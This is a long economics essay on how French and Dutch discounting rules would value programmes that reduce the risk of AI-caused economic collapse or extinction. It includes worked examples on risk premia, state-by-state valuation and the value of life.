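The multiplier for disasters works best when applied to the benefit, because there it stays correct whenever the disaster happens. Supporters of a third view extend that reasoning to every kind of risk. They want analysts to estimate a measure's benefits in each possible future and weight them by what a euro is worth to people in that future. The discount rate then contains no risk premium.

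When risk is counted in the benefits, the calculation doesn't need a beta, so analysts no longer have to argue about whether a safety measure's beta is −1, 0 or 1. They must instead describe the possible futures and give each one a probability.

### What the premium method takes for granted

An analyst can charge for risk either by reducing the expected benefit or by raising the rate. In 2013 the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public investment institution, argued for reducing the benefit. Its case appears in the Centre d'Analyse Stratégique's *Evaluation d'une infrastructure avec prise en compte du risque « au numérateur »* (2013), a set of slides for the Quinet commission. The calculation has two steps:

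risk deduction = γ × (covariance of the benefit and GDP ÷ expected GDP)

present value = (expected benefit − risk deduction) ÷ (1 + risk-free rate)^years

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. It is positive for a toll road but negative for a stockpile, so the deduction for risk becomes an addition to the stockpile's benefits.

The deduction works well for ordinary fluctuations. The toll road pays 120 euros in a boom, when people consume 36,000 euros each, and 80 euros in an equally likely slump, when they consume 24,000. The covariance of its payoff with consumption is 120,000. With a gamma of 2, the deduction is 2 × 120,000 ÷ 30,000, or 8 euros, so the road's expected 100 euros are worth 92 certain euros. This is close to the 92.3 euros that a full state-by-state valuation gives.

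Moving the deduction into the rate requires more assumptions: either the shocks to GDP are small, or GDP and the project's benefits both grow at rates that follow a bell curve whose shape stays the same from year to year. The Caisse des Dépôts thought neither assumption suited a long-term investor. If they were true, it argued, the market's risk premium would be at most 1 point, whereas investors demanded 3 to 4. Statistical tests also rejected the bell curve for French growth from 1949 to 2012 and for the calmer years after 1992.

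The benefits of infrastructure don't follow a bell curve either. Traffic on Spanish motorways fell by 20 percent between 2008 and 2011, and Orly airport near Paris has lost 10 percent of its traffic in one year.

The spread of growth also changes over time. The annex to the 2025 report of the Werkgroep discontovoet describes an estimate for the United States in which the economy spends 96 percent of the time in a favourable regime and the rest in deep recession, and bad years tend to follow one another. Starting from the favourable regime, the risk-free rate for a benefit 100 years away is almost a full percentage point lower than for a benefit next year. The 2015 Werkgroep discontovoet similarly wrote that discounting an expected benefit at a single rate is a reasonable guide only if the risks are more or less normally distributed and people can spread them.

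The formula for the deduction also fails in disasters, because it is an approximation for moderate shocks. Suppose again that there is a 2 percent chance of a disaster that halves consumption, and that a measure helps only in that disaster. The formula makes each expected euro of help worth 2.0 certain euros, while the full calculation makes it worth 3.8. The analyst therefore has to use the actual worth of a euro in the disaster, as well as taking risk out of the rate.

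### Valuing each future separately

According to the 2015 Werkgroep discontovoet, a state-by-state valuation amounts to giving each possible future its own discount rate, with higher rates for futures in which people are richer.

For example, take a country where people consume 30,000 euros each today. In 30 years they might consume 30,000, 40,000 or 50,000, and a disaster might halve any of these amounts. With a gamma of 2, and equal weight on welfare now and later, a euro in 30 years has the following worth today:

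| Consumption per person in year 30 | Worth today of one euro then | Equivalent yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.36 | 3.5% |
| 40,000 | 0.56 | 1.9% |
| 30,000 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 20,000 (40,000, halved) | 2.25 | −2.7% |
| 15,000 (30,000, halved) | 4.00 | −4.5% |

No single rate can replace the table, because the last column shows that a euro in the same year needs a rate of 3.5 percent in one future and −4.5 percent in another. Most of a toll road's benefits fall in the upper rows and most of a stockpile's in the lower ones, and the analyst can value both correctly without estimating their betas.

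A weakness of valuing each future separately is that the analyst must explicitly choose a gamma, and the whole second column depends on it. A euro in the poorest future is worth 2 euros today at a gamma of 1 and 8 at a gamma of 3. An analyst who uses the premium method can avoid this choice by taking the premium from market prices.

### A motorway in five futures

The Caisse des Dépôts tried its method on an imaginary motorway, using a gamma of 2 and a risk-free rate of 3 percent. It described five paths for the French economy until 2027 and gave the central path a probability of 50 percent and the other four 12.5 percent each. A stake in the motorway had these values:

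| Path of the economy | Value of the stake (million euros) |
|---|---|
| Deflation | 190 |
| Oil shock | 219 |
| Central path | 272 |
| Rebound | 317 |
| Return to the growth of the post-war decades | 449 |

The deduction for risk is small, even though the best future is worth more than twice as much as the worst. In the Centre d'Analyse Stratégique slides, the expected value is 273 million euros, and the deduction lowers it by 3.0 percent, to 265 million. When the analysts changed the probabilities, the deduction ranged from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, equivalent to adding 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points to the 3 percent discount rate. Private valuers used a rate of 8.5 percent, or roughly 6.4 percent after 2 percent inflation.

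The figures are not entirely consistent. A later slide gives the average of the five values as 283 million, which matches the probabilities. With that average, the deduction would be about 6 percent, still far below the deduction implied by the private rate.

The analysts also tried a version in which the five paths determine the risk-free rate. A future with fast growth then has a high rate, which offsets its larger benefits. The stake was worth 247 million in the best future and 207 million in the worst, and allowing for risk made no difference to its overall value of 238 million. A public investor could therefore ignore risk for this motorway in these futures.

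None of the five paths includes a collapse, however. The slides include a proposal to repeat the exercise with a 2 percent yearly chance that GDP falls by 30 percent, because only events of that kind could explain the premium investors demand. Under the standard theory, this risk would add about 0.6 points to the premium at a gamma of 2 and 1.9 points at a gamma of 4. The result is still below the 3 to 4 points in the market.

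A final slide compares the available methods and suggests, with a question mark, that using a beta outside its proper range would cause only a small error in practice. That is plausible for a motorway in these five futures, but not for a measure that helps only in a disaster.

### Why disasters defeat the formula

Two numbers fully describe a bell curve: its centre and its width. Other distributions need more numbers, which statisticians call cumulants. The third depends on skewness, which is negative if bad surprises tend to be larger than good ones. The fourth depends on excess kurtosis, which shows how much more common extreme outcomes are than under a bell curve. Martin (2013), in *Consumption-Based Asset Pricing with Higher Cumulants*, used them to write the risk-free rate for any distribution of growth, as long as each year's growth is independent of the last:

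risk-free rate = δ + γμ − ½γ²σ² + (S/6)γ³σ³ − (K/24)γ⁴σ⁴ + further terms

Here S is skewness, K is excess kurtosis, and the other symbols are those of the Ramsey rule. With a normal distribution, S, K and all later terms are zero, so the rule stops at the third term. With rare disasters, the sum has infinitely many terms. Each further term contains another factor of gamma, so a large fall in consumption still matters many terms later.

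The annex to the 2025 Dutch report describes Martin's results for Barro's model of wars and depressions. A rule that uses only the mean and variance of growth is very inaccurate, especially for the risk-free rate. Adding skewness and excess kurtosis still leaves the risk-free rate 2 percentage points above the correct value in the model. An error of that size would cut the present value of a benefit that is certain to arrive in 30 years by more than 40 percent.

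Martin's starkest example shows where the error comes from. He took a model with a gamma of 4 and added a disaster that strikes once in 1,000 years on average and destroys 64 percent of consumption, as the Second World War did to output per head in Germany and Greece. The disaster lowers the risk-free rate by 5.9 points and raises the equity premium by 3.7. The fall in the risk-free rate is

yearly probability × ((1 − L)^−γ − 1)

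where L is the share of consumption lost. Expanding this expression term by term shows that the effects on the mean and variance of growth account for only about 1.2 of the 5.9 points. Skewness and excess kurtosis account for another 2.3. The remaining 2.3 or so come from terms that even the longer rule leaves out.

The same expression is very sensitive to the size of the disaster. If the disaster destroys 60 percent of consumption instead of 64, the risk-free rate falls by 3.8 percentage points instead of 5.9, and if it destroys half, the rate falls by 1.5. Nobody could learn the right figure from experience, since a century of data has less than a 10 percent chance of containing even one such event. When Martin simulated 100 years of data from an economy with disasters and tried to recover its parameters, the estimates were biased and very inaccurate.

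This result is awkward for governments. The premium method gives the wrong answer when disasters matter. Valuing each future separately gives the right answer, but it requires the probability and size of the disaster, the figures Martin found hardest to establish.

### Who would supply the probabilities

In the motorway example, the probabilities barely mattered, as the value after the deduction stayed between 261 and 269 million euros whether the central path had a probability of 20 or 80 percent. But the value of a prevention measure depends directly on the probabilities. If the measure lowers the chance of disaster by half as much as the analyst assumed, it is worth half as much.

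An analyst can start from past GDP to assess booms and slumps, but there is no comparable record for disasters that AI systems could cause. Martin instead infers how much investors fear disasters from share and bond prices. However, those prices reflect the fear of all collapses, including wars and depressions, and don't show how much of that fear concerns AI.

The Netherlands used a simpler version of this approach between 1995 and 2002. The official rate was a risk-free 4 percent, and analysts presented a project's risks as scenarios and sensitivity tests. Ministers could see how much the benefits differed between a good and a bad future, but nobody converted that difference into an amount of money. Official guidance in 2000 advised analysts to price the risk. In 2003 a commission added a premium of 3 percentage points to the rate and allowed analysts to calculate a beta for each project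 in larger studies, but according to the 2015 Werkgroep discontovoet, they rarely did.

The experience suggests that officials will not maintain a demanding method on their own initiative, but it doesn't show that putting risk in the rate removes the need for judgement. In an example from the 2015 report, an analyst compares a government data centre with renting space from a commercial company. Such companies have average financing costs of 12 percent, but the analyst lowers the rate to 9 percent because the government's need for storage hardly varies with the economy. The group itself called that reduction arbitrary, although reasoned, and it raises the present value of a payment ten years away by almost a third.

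Sponsors could also choose the probabilities that suit them, and this is harder to detect than a convenient beta. If a sponsor claims that a programme lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.5, its appraised value rises by a fifth, and reviewers would have no data with which to reject the higher figure. To gain as much through the Dutch discount rate on a benefit 30 years away, the sponsor would have to persuade reviewers that the beta is about 0.78 instead of 1, which current rules would not allow.

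The scenario tests that Quinet proposed for large projects are a partial remedy. They apply the risk premium to each year's costs and benefits, and are done alongside the usual calculation with a premium in the discount rate. Every sponsor would have to use the same scenarios, so none could invent one that favoured its own project. The commission also called for independent second opinions and described optimism bias as "the scourge of project evaluations". It noted that France had barely applied an earlier commission's principles for dealing with risk.

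Standard scenarios would settle only part of the question for AI. A government could publish one or two official disaster scenarios, each with a size, a duration and a probability without new measures. All sponsors would then use the same loss of consumption and the same value for a euro in the disaster. But they would still have to estimate how much their own measure lowers the probability, which is the figure they have the strongest interest in exaggerating.

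### A programme with an expected benefit of one billion euros

An invented worked example shows the differences. The French and Dutch reports on discounting take their examples mainly from roads, railways, dykes and hospitals, and they don't establish whether either government has ever appraised an AI safety measure.

Suppose a country's 10 million people will each consume 40,000 euros a year in 30 years' time. There is a 2 percent chance that an AI disaster in that year halves everyone's consumption for one year, without killing anyone. The loss would be 200 billion euros. A programme of testing and security lowers the chance to 1.5 percent, so it saves half a percent of 200 billion, or 1 billion euros, on average. This amount already includes economic growth up to year 30, so the analyst only has to discount it.

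| Method | France (million euros) | Netherlands (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Default or standard rate, beta of 1 | 389 | 437 |
| Beta of 0 | 699 | 1,000 |
| Beta of −1 | 1,272 | 2,344 |
| Loss valued state by state, beta of 1 for the waiting | 777 | 873 |

Under current rules, an analyst would use the top row, which uses rates of 3.2 percent for France and 2.8 percent for the Netherlands. Before the latest revisions, the French rate of 4.5 percent would have given 267 million euros and the Dutch rate of 2.25 percent would have given 513 million. The Dutch high rate, meant for congestion benefits, would give 291 million. Only a French sponsor who justifies departing from the default could use the rows for a beta of 0 and −1.

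The bottom row raises the benefit from 1 to 2 billion euros, using the multiplier of 2 for preventing a halving of consumption at a gamma of 2. It then applies the ordinary rate, because the loss is proportional to the size of the economy. I think this is the most defensible row for a prevention programme. The official rates give half as much because they leave out the extra value of money in a disaster. A beta of −1 overshoots this row by a factor of 1.6 in France and 2.7 in the Netherlands.

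A government that insisted on a single rate could find one that gives the bottom row. That rate is about 0.84 percent for France, which implies a beta of −0.18, and about 0.45 percent for the Netherlands, which implies a beta of 0.16. The same programme would therefore need a negative beta in France and a positive one in the Netherlands.

The French figure also depends on which gamma the analyst uses. The committee behind the 2021 rule used 2.478. With that value, the multiplier for preventing a halving of consumption is about 2.4 instead of 2, and the programme is worth 939 million euros.

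The bottom row is still a hybrid, since it values the disaster state by state but relies on an official rate for the 30 years before it. A complete state-by-state valuation uses no official rate. Suppose consumption per person in year 30 might be 30,000, 40,000 or 50,000 euros, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent, and that the programme has the same effect on the chance of disaster in each case:

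| Consumption per person in year 30 | Expected consumption saved (million euros) | With the multiplier of 2 | Worth today of a euro in a normal year | Value today (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 750 | 1,500 | 1.00 | 1,500 |
| 40,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.56 | 1,125 |
| 50,000 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 0.36 | 900 |

The probability-weighted average is 1,163 million euros. The programme saves the least consumption if the country stays at today's level, but it is worth the most in that case because people are poorer than in the other cases.

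This valuation gives equal weight to welfare now and in 30 years. With a time preference of 1.1 percent, the average answer in the expert survey that the Dutch group reports, the valuation falls to about 840 million, below the Dutch figure of 873 million. The complete method therefore leaves open the old disagreement about how much a government should care about people who live later, but expresses it as a separate number that a minister can see.

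### Counting the same disaster twice

Official rates may already include some of the aversion to disasters that the multiplier is meant to capture. The French rate includes it explicitly, because the committee's model allows for disasters. The Dutch rate can include it through market prices. If people demand a high return on shares because shares collapse in a catastrophe, part of the Dutch premium is compensation for disaster risk.

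The amount of double counting depends on where the analyst applies the multiplier. Suppose investors already expect the 2 percent chance of a disaster that halves consumption. Because money is scarce in the disaster, an expected euro from an average project is worth 1.03 euros in a normal year, and the market rate for a beta of 1 reflects this. Dividing by 1.03 removes the double counting and lowers the Dutch figure from 873 to 848 million euros.

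If investors thought the chance was 20 percent, the correction would be much larger. An expected euro from an average project would be worth 1.33 normal euros, and the value of lowering the chance from 20 to 19.5 percent would fall from 873 to 655 million.

The rest of the premium, which covers wars, depressions and ordinary slumps, causes no double counting here, because the programme's benefit is exposed to those risks like any other benefit with a beta of 1.

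Combining the multiplier with a negative beta would be a much more serious mistake, because it counts the scarcity of money in a disaster twice, once in the rate and once in the benefit. The programme would appear to be worth 2.5 billion euros in France, three times the figure in the bottom row, and 4.7 billion in the Netherlands, more than five times the figure there. A sponsor could defend each step separately by citing a respectable theory, so a reviewer would have to check whether both had been used.

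### The rate against the probability

Suppose the programme costs 300 million euros today. Turning the calculation round gives the smallest cut in the probability of disaster, in percentage points, that would justify the cost:

| Method | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Default or standard rate, beta of 1 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Loss valued state by state, beta of 1 for the waiting | 0.19 | 0.17 |
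| Beta of −1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The programme passes under every method in the table if its true effect is to lower the chance by 0.5 points, and fails under every one, including a beta of −1, if the effect is 0.05 points. In the Netherlands, the choice of method changes the result only if the true effect is between 0.06 and 0.34 points, and in France only if it is between 0.12 and 0.39.

That range is wide enough that a programme could easily fall inside it. But the discount rate would be the main uncertainty only if the evidence about the programme's effect were remarkably good. The most generous and the ordinary Dutch valuations differ by a factor of 5.4, whereas estimates of how much an evaluation programme lowers the chance of a disaster could differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

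The disaster's size and length matter nearly as much. If the disaster destroyed 21 percent of consumption, the average in Barro's data, and the programme still lowered its probability by 0.5 percentage points, the expected consumption saved would fall from 1 billion to 420 million euros and the multiplier from 2 to 1.27. The Dutch state-by-state figure would drop from 873 to 232 million, and the programme would no longer cover its cost. If consumption stayed halved for five years instead of one, the figure would be nearly five times as high.

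Publishing the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost may therefore be more useful than publishing a single net value. A minister can ask security specialists whether a reduction of 0.17 percentage points is believable, but hardly anyone can judge whether 873 million euros is the right value. This approach also stops the sponsor from choosing the most important number. The specialists may have no answer, but the minister would at least know that the decision depends on their judgement.

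Dutch analysts list effects they cannot quantify as "PM" items, from *pro memorie*, which appear in the report without an amount. The 2025 Werkgroep discontovoet pointed out that a lower discount rate has no influence on these items, and asked for research into replacing them with numbers. It was thinking mainly of nature, whose benefits Dutch analyses hardly ever express in money. An AI safety programme's unknown effect on the chance of a disaster would probably also be listed as a PM item, and would then add nothing to the calculated net value, whether the discount rate was 4.2 percent or −2.8 percent.

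## When a disaster would leave no survivors

The worked example in the previous section assumed an AI disaster that halved consumption for a year and killed nobody. The insurance argument depends on there being survivors, because it values a euro more when its recipients are poorer. If a disaster kills everyone, a euro that arrives afterwards is worth nothing because nobody is left to receive it.

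At a gamma of 2, a euro of emergency help is worth four normal euros if consumption has halved and 100 if it has fallen by 90 percent, but nothing if nobody survives to use it. A stockpile that keeps some people alive in a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone has prevented extinction, so an analyst should value it as prevention.

Prevention still matters, but the earlier formula for it, in which each euro of consumption saved is worth 1/(1 − L) normal euros, stops working:

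| Share of consumption lost (L) | Value of each euro saved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 100% | no limit |

The multiplier becomes so large because the formula treats extinction as extreme poverty, with consumption close to zero. With a gamma of 2, the welfare from consumption c is −1/c, which falls without limit as c approaches zero. But a person living on 30 euros a year, a thousandth of 30,000, soon dies. People do not behave as if death were infinitely bad, since they take dangerous jobs for a modest rise in pay.

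Market prices are no help here, because no investor would be left to receive a payout. In the standard theory, investors who fear extinction require a higher return on every asset, safe or risky, because any asset might never pay out. That raises the risk-free rate and leaves the risk premium unchanged. Fear of a collapse that people survive instead lowers the risk-free rate and raises the premium.

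### Putting a limit on the loss

The infinite value can appear even if nobody assumes a total loss. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, started from the fact that we have observed too few extreme events to know how likely they are. An analyst who accounts for this uncertainty gets a fat-tailed probability distribution, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as its severity increases.

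At a gamma of 2, each halving of consumption makes a euro four times as valuable. If each halving is more than a quarter as likely as the one before, it adds more to the average value of a future euro than the last one did, and that average has no limit. With a fat tail, this happens at any gamma above zero. Economists call this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that society should give up almost everything today to secure a little consumption later.

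Weitzman did not take it literally and proposed a limit modelled on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much money people will trade for a small reduction in their risk of death. His version is the rate at which society would give up consumption to lower the risk that civilisation or the natural world ends. He thought this number was "presumably very big" and that cost-benefit analysis would then depend on it more than on discounting.

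This makes the quantity finite, but its value is unknown. Workers' choices between safer and riskier jobs reveal a price for risks to their own lives, but no comparable choices reveal a price for the risk of ending civilisation. The probabilities are about as uncertain. Weitzman put the chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries at 5 percent, and called such figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

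Martin and Pindyck (2021), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, start from the ordinary value of a statistical life and convert it into an equivalent fall in consumption. Studies of risky choices estimate this value at 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, averaging about 7. At a gamma of 2, a person with consumption of 1 has a welfare of −1. At the average value, death lowers welfare by 7 to −8, the same as the welfare of someone who consumes an eighth as much. A death is therefore as bad as an 88 percent fall in one person's consumption. The equivalent fall is 73 percent at a gamma of 3 and 58 percent at a gamma of 4.

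Only the first row of the table, a loss of half, passes this test. At a gamma of 2, a loss of 90 percent is slightly worse than death and a loss of 99 percent is far worse, so the multipliers of 10 and above apply to losses that people's choices imply are worse than dying.

A disaster can also kill many people without making the survivors poorer. The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed 4 to 5 percent of the populations of Europe and the United States but barely affected survivors' consumption. Martin and Pindyck calculate that the death of 5 percent of a population is as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption. They estimate that society should be willing to permanently give up more than 10 percent of its consumption to eliminate major pandemics. A French beta relates benefits to GDP per head, so it would reflect almost none of the harm from these deaths.

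Their model does not cover extinction, however. Each catastrophe in it multiplies the population by a number above zero, so somebody always survives. It also counts what heirs and others gain from the wealth of the dead, but extinction would leave nobody to receive those gains.

### Why beta drops out

To value an extinction, an analyst needs a scale on which being alive counts for more than being dead. The function −1/c fails, because it makes every living person's welfare negative. If death counted as zero, dying would look like an improvement. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones solved this problem in a study of health spending by adding a constant, and Jones later used the same device in models of AI. With a constant of 7, the welfare from one year of life is

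u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's average, and death has a welfare of zero. At today's average consumption, a year of life yields 6 units of welfare. One more unit of consumption adds 1 unit of welfare at the margin, so people would value a year of life at six years' consumption. This multiple is within the range of 3 to 10. For somebody who consumes 30,000 euros a year, a year of life would be worth 180,000 euros.

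In general, the money value of a year of life is the welfare it brings divided by marginal utility, which economists write as u'(c):

money value of a year of life = u(c) / u'(c)

Suppose a measure saves a year of life in year t. To find its value today, the analyst multiplies the money value by a discount factor. That factor contains the marginal utility of year t relative to today's, because a euro counts for less when people are richer:

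discount factor = e^(−(δ + h)t) × u'(c in year t) / u'(c today)

Time preference is δ, as before. The background hazard, h, is the yearly chance that humanity ends for some reason the measure does not affect, in which case nobody would live the year it saved. Multiplying the two expressions gives

value today = e^(−(δ + h)t) × u(c in year t) / u'(c today)

The marginal utility of year t cancels, because it is in the denominator of the first expression and the numerator of the second. Beta affects a project's value only through the link between its benefits and marginal utility in the year they arrive, so beta and the risk premium no longer matter. This leaves the expected welfare of the years saved, reduced for time preference and for the chance that something else ends humanity first.

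Suppose consumption triples:

| | Today | After consumption triples |
|---|---|---|
| Money value of a year of life, in years of today's consumption | 6 | 60 |
| Marginal utility | 1 | 1/9 |
| Welfare value of a year of life | 6 | 6.67 |

The money value rises tenfold, but the welfare value rises by only 11 percent. Using the future money value with a low discount rate would overstate the case for saving people in a rich future, and using today's money value with a high rate would understate it.

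The same holds if the future is uncertain. In the earlier state-by-state valuation, people in year 30 consumed 30,000, 40,000 or 50,000 euros, and the programme was worth 1,500 million euros in the poorest future but 900 million in the richest. If the disaster would kill everyone, a year of life has a welfare of 6.0, 6.25 and 6.4 in the three futures. The richest future now counts only 7 percent more than the poorest.

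Reducing the risk of a disaster is worth much more if nobody would survive it. In the earlier example, a country has 10 million people who each consume 30,000 euros, and an evaluation programme lowers the chance of disaster from 2 to 1.99 percent. If the disaster halves consumption for a year, the programme is worth about 30 million euros. If it kills everyone and each person would have lived another 40 years at today's level of consumption, the programme is worth 7.2 billion euros, or 240 times as much, before any discounting for time preference or other hazards.

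The calculation is reliable only for small changes in risk. By the same arithmetic, removing the whole 2 percent risk would be worth 4.8 years of consumption per person, which nobody can pay out of one year's income. Under the welfare function itself, people would give up about 83 percent of one year's consumption. Martin and Pindyck point out a similar problem with the ordinary value of a statistical life, which, when applied to a whole population, can easily exceed the present value of everything the country is expected to produce over the next 40 years.

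### How fast official values of life rise

Beta drops out only if the money value of life in the appraisal rises as quickly as the theory requires, which with a gamma of 2 is slightly faster than the square of consumption. Neither government assumes that it rises nearly that fast.

In France, the Quinet commission of 2013 recommended a value of 3 million euros for a statistical life and let it rise in line with GDP per head. In the Netherlands, the 2015 Werkgroep discontovoet advised analysts to hold the value of health constant, whether they measure it in healthy life years or in statistical lives. The table shows what each assumption does to the welfare value of a year of life if consumption triples:

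| How the money value moves | Money value (6 today) | Welfare value (6 today) | Change in welfare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the theory requires | 60 | 6.7 | +11% |
| In proportion to income (France) | 18 | 2.0 | −67% |
| With an income elasticity of 0.55 | 11 | 1.2 | −80% |
| Constant (Dutch advice of 2015) | 6 | 0.7 | −89% |

The third row matters because it comes from data. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that the value of a statistical life rises by only 0.5 to 0.6 percent when income rises by 1 percent, and a proof by Louis Kaplow that such a low figure is inconsistent with a gamma above 1. Either people dislike unequal consumption less than governments assume, or comparisons between richer and poorer people today are a poor guide to how a society's valuation of life changes as it grows richer.

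The algebra behind the cancellation is therefore sound, but the empirical link it depends on is weak. Martin and Pindyck do not adopt the cancellation themselves. They set the value of a life in proportion to wealth, as France does. At a gamma of 2, the welfare lost through a death in their formula is 7/c, which falls to a third if consumption triples. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation that a richer person's life has a higher money value because that person "has more utility to lose".

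The Dutch group held health values constant because it thought the net effect of two trends was too uncertain to prescribe. Rising incomes make people value health more, but medical progress makes health easier to produce. This reasoning is sensible for an extra year of hospital treatment, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because better medicine can't make up for the loss of the whole population.

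The 2025 Werkgroep discontovoet leaves changes in relative prices to long-term scenarios, manuals for each policy field and prescribed key figures. Whether a Dutch analyst may let the value of life rise therefore depends on the manual for the field, and the 2015 advice is not a general rule of the current discounting system. In practice, analysts might often keep the value constant, because they have few accepted figures for price changes and rarely have the money to research their own.

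For a year of life saved in 30 years and worth 180,000 euros at today's income, the assumptions give these present values:

| Method | Value today (euros) |
|---|---|
| Theory, with growth of 1.8% a year and no time preference or hazard | 192,000 |
| Dutch standard rate, value rising by 1.8% a year | 134,000 |
| French default rate, value rising with GDP per head | 113,000 |
| Dutch standard rate, constant value | 79,000 |

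The last row shows the result of a common error, which is to discount a constant benefit at the rate for a beta of 1. If the value of life did not change with incomes, the Dutch formula would give a discount rate of zero and a present value of 180,000 euros, close to the theoretical figure.

The French formulas nearly reproduce the cancellation if an analyst lets the value of life rise as fast as marginal utility falls. The committee behind the 2021 rule used a gamma of 2.478, so the value would need a beta of about 2.478. The discount rate is then 6.16 percent and the expected growth of the benefit 5.61 percent, which leaves a net rate of 0.54 percent. In theory, only time preference should remain, which the committee put at 0.44 percent. The French system could therefore accommodate the result without a new discount rule, but it would have to drop its assumption that the value of life rises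 only in proportion to income, which gives a net rate of 1.6 percent.

### Extinction as part of the discount rate

The Dutch rate does not include the risk of extinction. A footnote in the 2025 report of the Werkgroep discontovoet states that the report's welfare function assumes there will always be future citizens. The footnote mentions an alternative from the economist Nicholas Stern, whose 2007 review of climate policy added a fixed 0.1 percent a year to the Ramsey rule for the risk of extinction, separate from time preference, which he set at zero. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of extinction over a century is almost 10 percent.

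For a road or a hospital, a fixed addition to the discount rate is a sensible approximation, because neither would have users if humanity went extinct and neither changes the chance of that. The addition is also small, reducing the value of a benefit in 30 years by about 3 percent.

A safety measure against extinction changes the risk of extinction, which a fixed discount rate holds constant. If an analyst discounts at 0.1 percent both with and without the measure, the calculation leaves out the benefit of the lower risk, however well the measure works. The analyst instead has to calculate the expected value of the future at each level of risk and take the difference.

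Suppose a programme lowers next year's chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and after that the background hazard applies. With constant consumption and population, and a year of life worth 180,000 euros, the programme has these values:

| Whose welfare counts | Background hazard | Time preference | Years of welfare at stake | Value per person (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, now and later | 0.1% | 0 | 1,000 | 18,000 |
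| Everyone, now and later | 1% | 0 | 100 | 1,800 |
| Everyone, now and later | 0.1% | 1.1% | 83 | 1,500 |
| Only people alive today | – | 0 | 40 | 720 |

The same cut in risk is worth ten times as much when the background hazard is 0.1 percent as when it is 1 percent, because at the higher hazard something else would probably soon destroy the future that the programme saved. A high hazard is therefore a reason to expect many useful safety measures, but it lowers the value of each one taken alone.

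The last row excludes people who have not been born. Whether a government should count them is an ethical question that data on wages or interest rates cannot settle, and Martin and Pindyck say they have nothing new to add to it. Most Dutch analyses stop after 100 years, which raises the same question. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and no time preference, that period contains only about 95 of the 1,000 expected years at stake.

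### Aversion to an early end

Adding up expected welfare year by year is also neutral about the risk of an early end for humanity, though it takes account of people's dislike of risky consumption. Many people would reject this neutrality. Suppose humanity can have either another 100 years for certain or an even chance of 50 or 150 years, with the same welfare in each year. Without time preference, the two options count as equally good because the average length is the same.

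Antoine Bommier, Bruno Lanz and Stéphane Zuber (2015), in *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?*, replaced this neutrality with risk aversion. They did not value a long future simply as the sum of its years, so shortening it by some number of years does more harm than extending it by the same number does good. One simple function of this type values a future of T years at 1 − e^(−0.01T). Under this function, an equal chance of 50 or 150 years is as good as 88 certain years, so society would give up 12 years from the average of 100 to avoid the gamble.

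They compared the two approaches in a model where pollution can cause the economy to collapse. If pollution does no harm, both can produce the same economy at the same interest rate. If pollution raises the risk of collapse, the approach that includes aversion to an early end leads to a much stricter policy.

Beta does not re-enter the calculation this way, because the calculation includes the welfare of future years but not the marginal utility of a euro in those years. It is hard to choose how strong the aversion should be. Both approaches can fit the same interest rate, so the market data behind the Dutch discount rate cannot be used to tell which one describes people better.

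## Whether AI disasters would come in rich or poor futures

Beta does not affect the calculation for a disaster that kills everyone, but it still matters for one with survivors. The insurance view and the view that benefits grow with the economy differ on whether survivable disasters come in poor or rich futures. An AI disaster can happen only if somebody builds powerful AI, which could also make people much richer. If such disasters occur mainly in rich futures, a measure against them brings its benefits when an extra euro matters least. The worked examples so far mostly assumed that a disaster is equally likely whether the economy does well or badly.

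### An example with four outcomes

Suppose consumption per person is 1 today and there is a 50 percent chance that powerful AI arrives within 30 years. Without it, consumption rises to 1.5. With it, consumption triples, but there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster. A severe disaster would leave people with 0.5, and a mild one would leave them with 2. At a gamma of 2, an extra unit of consumption has the following worth, compared with a unit today:

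| Outcome | Probability | Consumption | Worth of an extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No powerful AI | 50% | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| Powerful AI, no disaster | 45% | 3 | 0.11 |
| Powerful AI, severe disaster | 5% | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| Powerful AI, mild disaster | 5% | 2 | 0.25 |

The last two rows are alternatives, so each calculation uses only one of them.

Preventing the severe disaster raises consumption, c, from 0.5 to 3. Welfare, −1/c, rises from −2 to −0.33, so the 2.5 units of consumption saved add 1.67 units of welfare, or 0.67 each. A unit that is certain to arrive adds 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.45 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 4, or 0.47, units of expected welfare. Each unit saved is therefore worth 1.41 certain units, which makes prevention a hedge.

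Preventing the mild disaster adds only 0.17 units of welfare for each unit saved, while a unit received with certainty is worth 0.28. The ratio is 0.59, so prevention is a risky project, because victims of the mild disaster are still richer than people in the future without AI. It does worse than a toll road whose revenue follows consumption, which would have a ratio of 0.81.

Prevention breaks even with a payment that is certain if the disaster leaves consumption at about 1.05, slightly above today's level. A disaster that halves consumption in the AI future leaves it at 1.5, the same as in the future without AI, and prevention's ratio is then 0.75. Relief does better because it helps people only while they are poor. A small amount of relief has a ratio of 8.5 in the severe disaster, 1.5 in the one that halves consumption and 0.88 in the mild one.

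This changes the value of the earlier programme, which lowers the chance of a halving of consumption by half a percentage point. Its full state-by-state value was 1,163 million euros, assuming it lowers the chance equally in every future. If it lowers the chance only in a future where AI has tripled consumption to 90,000 euros, and the reduction still averages half a point overall, the value is 500 million. The disaster destroys three times as much as it would today, but each euro is worth a ninth as much. At a gamma of 1, the two effects would cancel out.

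An analyst who used the loss from the 90,000-euro future but discounted it at the standard Dutch rate would calculate a value of almost 2 billion euros. That rate is meant for an economy growing at an ordinary pace. The state-by-state method implies a rate of 7.6 percent for a euro in a future where consumption has tripled in 30 years.

### Growth and danger from the same source

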